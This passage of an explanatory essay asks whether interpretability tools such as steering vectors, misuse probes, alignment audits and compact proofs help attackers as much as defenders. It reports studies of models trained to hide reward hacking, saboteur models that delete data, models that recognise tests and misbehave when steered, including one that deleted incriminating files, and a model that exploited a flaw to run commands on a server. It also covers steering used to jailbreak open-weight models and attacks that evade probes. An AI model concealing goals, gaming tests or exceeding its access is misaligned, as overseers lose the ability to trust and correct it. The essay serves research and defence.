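| Phi-4, 14 billion | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 35 / 81 | 95 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 28 / 37 | 42 / 0 | 0 / no cases |

In Llama, the intervention broke nearly every correct minus sign and no correct plus signs. It removed minus signs whether or not they were mistakes, because the direction, as the researchers built it, separates the minus symbol from the plus symbol and has no component that separates correct minus signs from incorrect ones.

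A developer therefore couldn't leave the intervention on all the time. At Gemma's rates for determinants, changing every minus would do more good than harm only if about 60 per cent of them were wrong. Gemma solved 88 per cent of the determinant problems correctly, so the share of wrong minuses must be far lower.

Qwen's results on integration are an exception. The intervention flipped 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and none of 50 correct ones. The model may have been more confident in its correct signs, so a similar intervention didn't flip them. If so, an intervention that carries no information about correctness can still fix more signs than it breaks when a model is less confident in its mistakes.

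The intervention also favoured minus in some cases. In Mistral it turned most correct plus signs into minus signs, and in Llama it flipped 29 of 68 wrong plus signs in determinants, which happened to correct them. The formula allows for this because it reverses whatever push a layer gives. When a model is about to write a plus, an amplifier pushes towards plus, so reversing its push favours minus. A stamp pushes towards minus even then, so reversing it strengthens the plus, as it did in Gemma and Qwen. This account doesn't explain why Llama kept all 118 of its correct plus signs.

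The researchers also tried transplanting activations, which, at least in Mistral, was much better at causing errors than at repairing them. They replaced a layer's activations just before the sign with an average from other solutions. Averages from correct solutions repaired almost no errors, as the researchers had predicted, because stamp layers behave the same way in right and wrong solutions, so there is nothing useful to copy. Averages from wrong solutions broke 79 of 107 correct signs in Mistral, but none of 130 in Llama.

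All these figures concern only the sign. When models continued writing after a strong push, their solutions often ended without a readable final answer, so the number of repaired signs probably overstates how many problems a model would go on to solve.

### Why Phi resisted

Phi's signs became fixed late more consistently than any other model's, in 97 per cent of clear determinant errors and all integration errors. If finding a decision were enough to control it, Phi should have been among the easiest models to change, but the intervention flipped only 10 of its 281 wrong minus signs.

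The intervention shifted Phi's scores substantially but had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In determinants, it reduced the lead of wrong minus signs by 8.8 on average, nearly twice the 4.5 it achieved in Llama. But Phi's wrong signs in that task started with a median lead of 17.8, or odds of about 54 million to one, so a reduction of 8.8 still leaves odds of roughly 8,000 to one in favour of the minus.

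Phi also spreads the decision over about 15 layers, so changing two of them leaves most of the push in place. Even when the researchers adjusted the strength of the change for each case, only about half of the signs flipped. Other models have some of this redundancy too. In Qwen, changing either of the two layers alone, at lower strengths, flipped at most one of 143 wrong signs.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this kind of intervention works well on stamps and poorly on amplifiers, but their results don't fit that rule well. In integration, it removed 81 per cent of the wrong minus signs from Llama, the clearest amplifier, and 37 per cent from Qwen, the clearest stamp. The size of the lead and the number of layers that contribute to the decision look like better predictors, although five models are too few to settle it.

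### When control fails and when it succeeds

The symmetry claim has four premises, and the sign-error study mainly casts doubt on leverage, the premise that changing what researchers found changes the behaviour. When leverage fails, a published localisation is less useful for both harm and protection. The intervention that repaired so few of Phi's errors also broke only 2 of its 306 correct minus signs, so it would have helped a saboteur as little as a developer. Steering vectors that work unreliably are also less useful to both.

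Successful control lets someone choose what the model writes, so whether the result is correct depends on that person. Defenders need to know more than attackers to use this control. An editor correcting a fact has to know the truth, while someone who wants to mislead needs only a plausible falsehood. A developer repairing signs has to know which ones are wrong, but a saboteur who just wants Llama to fail at determinants could apply the intervention to every minus sign. The developer could use a program that computes determinants exactly to limit the intervention to wrong signs, but it would then be better to use the program's answer.

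## Probes: whether a tool that only reads is one-sided

Probes should be the most likely exception to the symmetry claim, because they read a model's activations without changing them. Google and Anthropic have built probes to detect attempts to misuse their models, and have published the probes' error rates and costs.

### Probes that detect misuse

People keep finding jailbreaks that get past a chatbot's refusals, so developers also monitor conversations for misuse. A second language model can read each conversation, but this may double the cost of the service. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations that the chatbot already computes.

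*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests that would help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to pick out because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The researchers trained the probes on labelled prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts that differed from the training examples.

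Very long prompts caused the most trouble. The simplest probe scores every word fragment and averages the scores, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless fragments has little effect on the average. Keeping only the highest scores solves this, but one probe that did so flagged 44 per cent of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a compromise that passes the activations through a small neural network, averages the scores over short stretches of text and keeps the highest average. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of the simplest probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a monitor.

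| Test | Simplest probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
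| Attacks disguised by a language model missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both did better than every probe on a combined score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, although the researchers write in places that their best probes outperform language models. The differences are small and the error bars wide, and the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The best results came from letting a probe decide the clear cases and Flash the uncertain ones, which made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

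The second check matters because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are attacks. At its error rates for short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so only one flag in 78 would be right.

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which relied on language models alone. That version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7 per cent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues added a linear probe that scores every conversation while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its answer. If the score is high, a language model also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores.

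Anthropic tried this on real traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored conversations without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent, clearing about 99 of every 100 conversations the probe had escalated. The full system used about a fortieth as much computing as an earlier design in which a language model checked everything.

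Testers then spent about 1,700 hours making 198,000 attempts to break the system. They found one serious weakness, but no attack that got the system to answer all eight target questions in enough detail. An earlier system without a probe had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four, so finding only one is encouraging but could be luck.

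Google has drawn on this research to put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, and Cunningham and colleagues say that their system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When a probe works as a steering vector

A linear probe multiplies the activations a by a vector of weights p. Since p has as many entries as a, anyone with white-box access can also add it to the activations, which always raises the probe's own score:

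$$p \cdot (a + \alpha p) = p \cdot a + \alpha\,\lVert p \rVert^2$$

This guarantees that the probe detects more of the concept, but not that the model's behaviour changes. In the linear model of steering, the change in behaviour depends on how well p lines up with the direction the model uses.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how reading and steering are related at the end of a model, where it chooses the next word. The model has a vector for each word in its vocabulary, and the better that vector matches the activations, the more likely the word is. Subtracting the vector for "king" from the one for "queen" gives a direction that measures how likely the model is to choose the female word over the male one. An ideal steering vector must change this measurement without changing the measurements for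 unrelated concepts, such as whether the text is in English or French.

A two-dimensional example shows why the two directions can differ. Suppose that the best probe for gender is (1, 0) and the best probe for language is (0.6, 0.8). Adding the gender probe to the activations raises the gender score by 1, but it also raises the language score by 0.6, so the text drifts towards French. Adding (0.8, −0.6) instead raises the gender score by 0.8 and leaves the language score unchanged, because

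$$0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$$

The probe would be the ideal steering vector only if the two probes were at right angles. Park and colleagues show how to convert a probe into a steering vector using statistics of the model's vocabulary. In a Llama 2 model, adding the converted gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" more likely than "king", while the preference between "king" and "King" stayed about the same.

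Another weakness of probes fitted to data is that they also pick up whatever happens to accompany the concept. If the French texts in a training set are mostly about men, a probe for French may partly measure maleness, and steering with it would then change both.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe's weights to the activations a "type mismatch", since the weights describe how to measure a point, not how to move it. Their alternative recalculates the push at each small step. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this method changes other concepts as little as possible. In tests on a language model and an image model, both methods produced the target concept, but adding the probe's weights often also made unrelated words or images more likely. These results apply to the final stage of a model, whereas people usually steer earlier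 layers.

Experiments on earlier layers also find that probes that read an attribute more accurately tend to be worse for steering. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained two sets of probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. One set read activations from a point where the model was about to state the attribute. The other read them from the end of the user's message, just before the model answers. The first set was slightly more accurate, at 94 to 98 per cent against 91 to 96. But steering with it changed the model's answers as intended on only 105 of 120 questions, compared with 117 for the second set. The first set was still effective for steering, and the researchers may have chosen the steering strength to suit the second.

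*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar split in every model it tested. The best direction for steering was closer to a simple difference of averages than the best direction for reading was. When the researchers transferred directions from one model to another, probes kept most of their accuracy, while steering vectors usually lost more of their effect. Part of the loss may come from the transfer method, but if this pattern holds generally, a published probe would help people monitor other models more than steer them.

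Some probes detect a behaviour without giving any control over it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing a direction that detected a behaviour better than chance had no effect on the behaviour in one model. Of the three directions tested, only the one with the best reading score made a difference when removed, of 4.8 percentage points. But *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, found no correlation between a probe's confidence and the effect of steering on the same question. Most of the signal overlapped with computations that the model needed for the task. The researchers could still use the probe to decide when the model should decline to answer, so it had a protective use despite giving little control.

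A developer can't rely on a probe staying harmless in this way. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), researchers restricted probes to directions that have a large effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, and the probes steered the model much better, often about as well as a difference of averages. Someone who can train a good probe can therefore often train a useful steering vector from the same examples.

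The main obstacle to steering with the deployed probes is access. Anthropic's probe has a single weight vector, but using it to steer Claude would require access to Claude's activations. Google's selected design isn't linear, so it has no such vector to add to a model's activations.

### Reading the user

A probe can also do harm without steering anything, if the person it reads would rather not be read. Chen and colleagues built their probes into a dashboard beside a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. The dashboard showed users what the model seemed to assume about them and let them change those assumptions. The researchers had no suitable conversations with known users, so they trained the probes on about 13,900 conversations that language models had generated.

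The model's assumptions about the user affected its answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. In a study with 19 people, the model shortened one participant's holiday from ten days to eight after the participant made the same change, and some women got more detailed answers by telling the model they were men. Without the dashboard, participants would have had little chance of noticing these differences.

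After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. All the participants were adults with degrees, so labelling everyone an adult woman with a college education would have scored higher, at about 86 per cent, assuming that nobody was over 64. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was higher for men (70 per cent) than for women (59 per cent). But a reading that is wrong about the user can still accurately show what the model has inferred. One man received suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman.

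Participants strongly favoured being able to see the model's assumptions, though five found it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Some feared that companies would use the information for targeted advertising. A company could do this with the same probes by keeping the results to itself, without reversing a sign or altering the model.

Probes that read users reverse the usual roles in the symmetry claim, because the developer already has access to the model's internals and users depend on the developer not to misuse it. With refusal, the worry is that outsiders will gain that access and undo the developer's safeguards.

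Misuse probes also monitor users, and training works the same way whatever the labels mean. A provider that can detect requests about weapons could train a probe to detect criticism of a government, much as the same steering method can strengthen a safety refusal or a censor's. Either probe would be cheap enough to run on every conversation. Even a well-meant probe disadvantages some users. Google's selected probe flagged 11 per cent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, and those users are often the people who protect computer systems.

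### When a probe becomes a training target

Developers might want to use a probe for training as well as monitoring. If it detects deception, for example, they could train the model to lower the probe's score, but this risks lowering the score without removing the deception.

Suppose that a model represents deception with strength s along a direction d. The probe's reading is then

$$r = s\,(p \cdot d)$$

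plus whatever else affects it. Training can lower r by reducing s, which makes the model less deceptive. It can also lower r by changing d, so that the model represents deception in a way that this probe no longer detects. The developer sees the same fall in the score either way. If another part of training rewards answers that happen to be deceptive, it will work against the first change but not the second. The probe would then have made the model harder to oversee, including for anyone who later relied on that probe in an audit.

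This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. A probe may also become inaccurate because researchers fit it to the model's activations at one point in time, and further training changes those activations. Park and colleagues note in their later paper that nothing guarantees a probe stays accurate outside the data it was trained on.

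Google's experience with automated search shows both the benefits and the risks of optimising a measure. Kramár and colleagues used the AlphaEvolve system to generate about 2,500 probe designs and select those with the fewest errors on a validation set. On separate test data, this closed about half the gap between the original design and the best achievable, but the gain was smaller than the validation scores suggested, partly because the search had favoured lucky results. In another search, for prompts that would get past safeguards, AlphaEvolve sometimes crashed the servers because the measure counted a missing response as a success. These searches optimised error rates and attack scores, not a probe's reading of a model in training, so they show only the general risk of optimising a measure.

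Researchers who favour careful use of probes in training reply that every training signal has this weakness. A model that learns from people's ratings can learn to look honest to the raters, and a probe may detect something that they miss. These researchers recommend training only lightly against any one probe, keeping others out of training as a check, and fitting a new probe to fresh examples afterwards. If the new probe detects deception where the old one doesn't, the old one has stopped working. This check works as long as researchers can still obtain examples that they know to be deceptive. It is weaker for the kinds of deception that people find hardest to recognise, where a probe would be most useful.

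Training on a model's internals is already an established research method. Cunningham and colleagues cite several techniques that fine-tune models with a target computed from their activations, and suggest using the classifiers' scores to help select the words a model generates. Anthropic's preventative steering avoids the most direct form of the problem because it doesn't reward the model for a low reading along the trait's vector. The reading may still become less accurate after training, which would matter to anyone who also uses persona vectors to monitor the model.

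### A detector that the provider keeps to itself

A misuse probe is closest to being one-sided when the provider of a closed model runs it and keeps the probe's weights private. Users can't add the probe's vector to the activations or switch the probe off. Reversing its sign would only produce a detector that blocks ordinary requests and lets attacks through, and only the provider could install it. Neither Kramár and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues describe publishing the weights of a production probe. Their published designs and error rates help other developers build their own probes without giving anyone a ready-made vector for Gemini or Claude.

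This protection comes from restricted access, not from the probe being read-only. If the weights of both the model and a linear probe leaked, attackers could test their prompts against the probe in private or turn it into a steering vector. If the model is open-weight, they could run it without the probe.

Secrecy also does nothing against attacks that don't depend on knowing the probe. Google's selected probe missed 42 per cent of the disguised attacks, which a language model produced by rewriting each harmful request once, without feedback from the probe. A more elaborate method that tried repeatedly and learned from its failures did not do significantly better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to a defence. The provider can also adapt by training a new probe on the attacks it discovers, which doesn't require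 retraining the model.

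## Audits for hidden objectives: whether inspection escapes the symmetry

An alignment audit looks for something harmful in the model, such as an objective it pursues but doesn't disclose, whereas a misuse probe looks for harmful requests. Whether auditing escapes the symmetry claim depends on what auditors have to do to a model to learn about it, and on what others can do with the results.

### The hidden-objective experiment

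An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting an objective themselves. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how the training score is calculated to get a high score, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams that didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

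So an audit can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and nobody can repeat the audit after learning the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. These agents could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search its training data. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

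If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of n agents succeeds would be

$$1 - 0.87^{\,n}$$

which reaches 43 per cent with only four agents. Pooling many runs therefore did no better than a perfect judge could have done with four. Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the right answer often got lost among the wrong ones.

Bricken and colleagues found that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning the auditing game, but an outside auditor of a closed model would often have neither. The researchers also caution that they developed and tested the agents on the same game, and that planted objectives may not resemble those that arise on their own.

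### When black-box tools work better

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour into a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

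| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words the auditor had supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box and use only a model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model wrote varied prompts, and without this help the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. The white-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On those models they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but on models with the stronger training they lowered it by almost 4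 percentage points.

One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features related to AI governance. Looking inside the model therefore helped, but with two of the black-box tools the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. No white-box tool helped with another model, which gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. When the agent had this model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

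Steering towards honesty made the agent worse because the steered models often admitted to faults that they didn't have.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an audit that relied only on what models said and did also succeeded. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. One researcher had two hours to review the results of an automated audit and correctly classified all five. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97 per cent.

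Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it combined results from thousands of conversations. For example, if 10 conversations out of 2,000 each score 9 points higher for sabotage, the average rises by only 0.045. The researchers hadn't trained these models to hide anything, so the experiment shows that the audit can catch careless sabotage, but not that it would catch a model that conceals its aims.

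Black-box audits may do well because many models' outputs reveal their hidden objectives. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that auditing agents without white-box tools found a planted bias more often in models whose written reasoning mentioned it, with a correlation of 0.79. In *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that varies how truthfully models explain their answers, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method when the explanations were faithful. Some white-box methods helped when explanations were missing or misleading, especially those that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the answer.

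Interpretability should therefore be most useful with models that don't explain themselves truthfully, which are also the models that auditors have most reason to worry about. The AuditBench models trained most strongly against confession should fit this description, yet white-box tools made the agent less successful with them. This may be partly because the agent often couldn't separate useful signals from noise or work out what the signals meant. Sheshadri and colleagues think this problem may shrink as agents improve. All these studies rely on planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results may depend on how researchers planted them and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

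Black-box tools are also dual-use. Supplying the first words of a model's answer can lead it to say things it would otherwise avoid, which can help an auditor uncover a secret or a user jailbreak the model.

### Tests that a model recognises

Another weakness of behavioural audits is that a model may behave well because it recognises the test. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic says it withheld the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. The company therefore didn't trust these tests to show how the model would act in a real emergency.

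Suppose that a model takes a share p of situations to be tests. It misbehaves at rate m₁ in those and at rate m₂ in the situations it takes to be real. An evaluation measures the mixture

$$m = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_2$$

If p is close to 1, the result depends almost entirely on m₁, although m₂ matters more once people use the model.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety-testing report published with the model, describes 100 scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to do something unethical. The model never took a misaligned action, but it mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time. That leaves at most 20 scenarios that it might have taken to be real. Even if it took all 20 to be real, a model that misbehaves in 14 per cent of such scenarios would have about a one-in-twenty chance of behaving well in all of them, because 0.86 to the power of 20 is about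 0.05. The perfect score therefore doesn't rule out a substantial rate of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's researchers tried to reduce p by writing to the model's activations. They collected 14 vectors that seemed related to test awareness. Some were sparse autoencoder features for subjects such as fiction or fake content, and others came from pairs of prompts that described the same kind of situation, once as a test and once as real. They then steered the model in the direction opposite to each vector and repeated the scenarios. With every vector, the model mentioned being tested less often. With some vectors it also began to misbehave, usually in 5 per cent of scenarios or fewer and in 8 to 9 per cent at most. In one scenario, it deleted files that would have incriminated it, which it had emphatically refused to do without steering.

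Strong steering in any direction might have had this effect, as steering with random vectors did in *The Rogue Scalpel*. To test this, the researchers also steered along ten random features, and the model took no misaligned actions. General damage to the model is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the highest rate is still the most extreme of 14 results. Anthropic also acknowledges that some vectors might mix test awareness with ethical behaviour, in which case subtracting them would weaken both.

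The results were better than those of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios without any steering. In a test about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. But an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 when steered. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in other ways.

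The same system card describes another way to audit by intervening. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model's scores for the next word fragment and the old model's:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and −1 gives the old one. Positive values magnify what training changed, which makes rare behaviours easier to spot. With these changes magnified, the model mentioned tests more often and earlier. It also became blunter with users who had their facts wrong, which may be a side effect of training against flattery.

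By April 2026, Anthropic was also measuring test awareness that a model doesn't mention. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a tool that translates activations into short, plain-language descriptions. Using it, the researchers found signs of test awareness in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in automated audits, mostly in turns where the text didn't mention it, compared with only about 0.3 per cent of turns in the company's own everyday programming use. A probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with these descriptions, so the percentages are rough.

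Steering an early version of Mythos Preview away from test awareness made it somewhat more likely to cooperate with misuse, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic had reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). Anthropic suggests that the model might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. But checking whether a request is a test may be one of the ways the model recognises misuse. If so, it would do the same in real use, and steering would have removed part of its ability to recognise misuse. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which explanation is right. He also notes that steering reduced how often the model mentioned tests but had less effect on awareness that it didn't mention, so a steered model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them.

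Models seem to be recognising tests more often. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. The more often models recognise tests, the less auditors can learn from behaviour alone and the more reason they have to intervene in the activations.

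### When the audit is an attack

Anthropic steered its models to make tests seem real, which also pushed them towards misbehaviour. *Breaking Bad* (2025), presented as a safety audit of eight open-weight models, steered the models directly towards harmful answers. It searched for the settings that worked best and measured each model's weakness by the share of harmful requests the model then answered.

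The Llama 3 models did worst. A compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 gave harmful answers to up to 91 per cent of requests with one steering method and 83 per cent with another. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B resisted both. Among the Qwen and Phi models, the smaller ones mostly gave fewer harmful answers than the larger ones, which may be because they have less harmful knowledge rather than stronger safeguards.

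Here the audit and the attack are one operation, and a better audit is a more successful attack. If J₁, J₂ and so on are the rates of harmful answers under each intervention the auditors tried, and J\* is the highest rate that any intervention could produce, then

$$\max_i J_i \le J^{*}$$

A high score proves that a model is vulnerable, but a low score may mean only that the auditors didn't search well enough, so they have good reason to improve the attack. The researchers acknowledge that their results also highlight the dual-use risks of steering.

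The two kinds of steering audit measure different things. Anthropic wanted to know how a model would behave if it didn't think it was being tested, which matters even if nobody attacks the model. *Breaking Bad* measures what someone with the weights could make a model do. That makes sense for open-weight models, but for a closed model the results would mostly describe the threat from insiders and thieves.

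### The tool, the access and the report

Amodei makes the most ambitious case for auditing. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He writes that Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, the company also recommends that white-box audits become standard in safety testing before release. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural tests aren't robust to sophisticated failures, such as a model that only pretends to be aligned.

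The tools used in an audit can also steer a model. One argument for favouring this work is that nobody can steer a model with an audit's finding, but that argument doesn't cover the tools. Amodei says that once researchers have found a feature, they can increase or decrease its importance. His example is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations because Anthropic had amplified the feature representing it. He also compares auditing to scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again, so his plan includes changing models as well as inspecting them.

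The vectors for test awareness are equally dual-use. Subtracting them let Anthropic check whether good behaviour was genuine, but someone who controls a model could subtract them to make it misbehave. Adding them might make a model behave better, at least temporarily, which could tempt a developer whose model is about to face an outside audit. Anthropic reports only the effects of subtracting them, so how well adding them would work is unknown.

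A second argument is that auditors work by agreement. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's leading public models, and Anthropic writes that it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluation organisations METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before its release. This arrangement does limit misuse by outsiders, because an auditor who is allowed to test a closed model but can't take its weights can't later steer copies of it.

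Agreement among auditors does less to protect the public from the developer, who decides which auditors to admit and has more access than any of them. Developers who audit themselves may also share their models' blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that many of the evaluators in that system card were models from the same family as the one they judged. Their agreement may therefore reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

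A developer could also use auditing tools to make a model pass an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues did this openly to create harder tests. Their automated system found prompts that made models confess, rewrote the confessions, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. According to their summary, the stronger version of this training reduced confessions from about 51 to 2 per cent of prompts in models trained on documents, and from 9 to 1 per cent in those trained on conversations. The models kept their hidden behaviours. In the hardest group, auditing tools succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on average, and none beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

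An auditor would also search for confessions, and the search becomes concealment only if the results are used to hide something. An honest developer could end up in the same position by training away each warning sign that an audit detects, as can happen with a probe. Outside auditors can guard against this by keeping some tests secret from the developer. They therefore have a reason not to publish everything, because developers can train their models against any public test.

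The remaining argument for auditing is that a developer can repair a fault before anyone else hears of it. This works best when the fault is in a closed model or another system that its owner can fix. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude had, for example, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. The company didn't name the organisations involved and left out details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified every government agency concerned. Readers could learn what kind of thing the model had done but not where to repeat it, and they had less evidence to check the company's judgement that the harm was minimal.

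Reports on planted faults carry less risk, since nobody relies on the models that contain them. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and auditing agent, which lets others test better tools. They also released the system that produced the models, including the part that trains them not to confess.

Attackers can use the figures in *Breaking Bad* to see which open-weight models are easiest to subvert, though these percentages are much less useful to them than a working vector. The developer of a vulnerable model can publish a repaired version, but anyone who wants the vulnerability can keep the old one.

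## Compact proofs: whether verification escapes the symmetry

Verification looks like the most promising exception to the symmetry claim, because a proof has no sign to reverse and, unlike an audit, can cover inputs nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) showed that understanding how a model works can make such proofs much shorter.

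### Finding the largest of four numbers

The researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. Each model has only about 8,300 weights. For each one, they wanted to prove a statement of the form

$$\text{accuracy} \ge b$$

where the accuracy is the share of all possible inputs that the model gets right, and b is the number that the proof guarantees.

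The obvious proof is to run the model on every input. There are

$$64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

of them, which is manageable, and the result is exact: on average, the models are right 99.92 per cent of the time. But each additional number in the sequence multiplies the inputs by 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that this proof would take about 2<sup>70</sup> times as much computing as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

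A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of the mechanism. Gross and colleagues found that the models weight each number in the sequence by its size and copy the one with the most weight. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

The output is therefore a weighted mixture of contributions from the four positions. This let the researchers prove that a model is right on a complicated sequence whenever it is right on certain simpler ones with at most three different values: the largest, the last and one other. To cover the sequence 5, 40, 12, 30, for example, the proof checks sequences such as 5, 40, 5, 30 and 12, 40, 12, 30. There are at most 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,144, ways to choose three values. For sequences of 20 numbers, such a proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88 per cent accuracy.

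The table shows averages for sequences of four.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check three values at a time | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Check two values at a time | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

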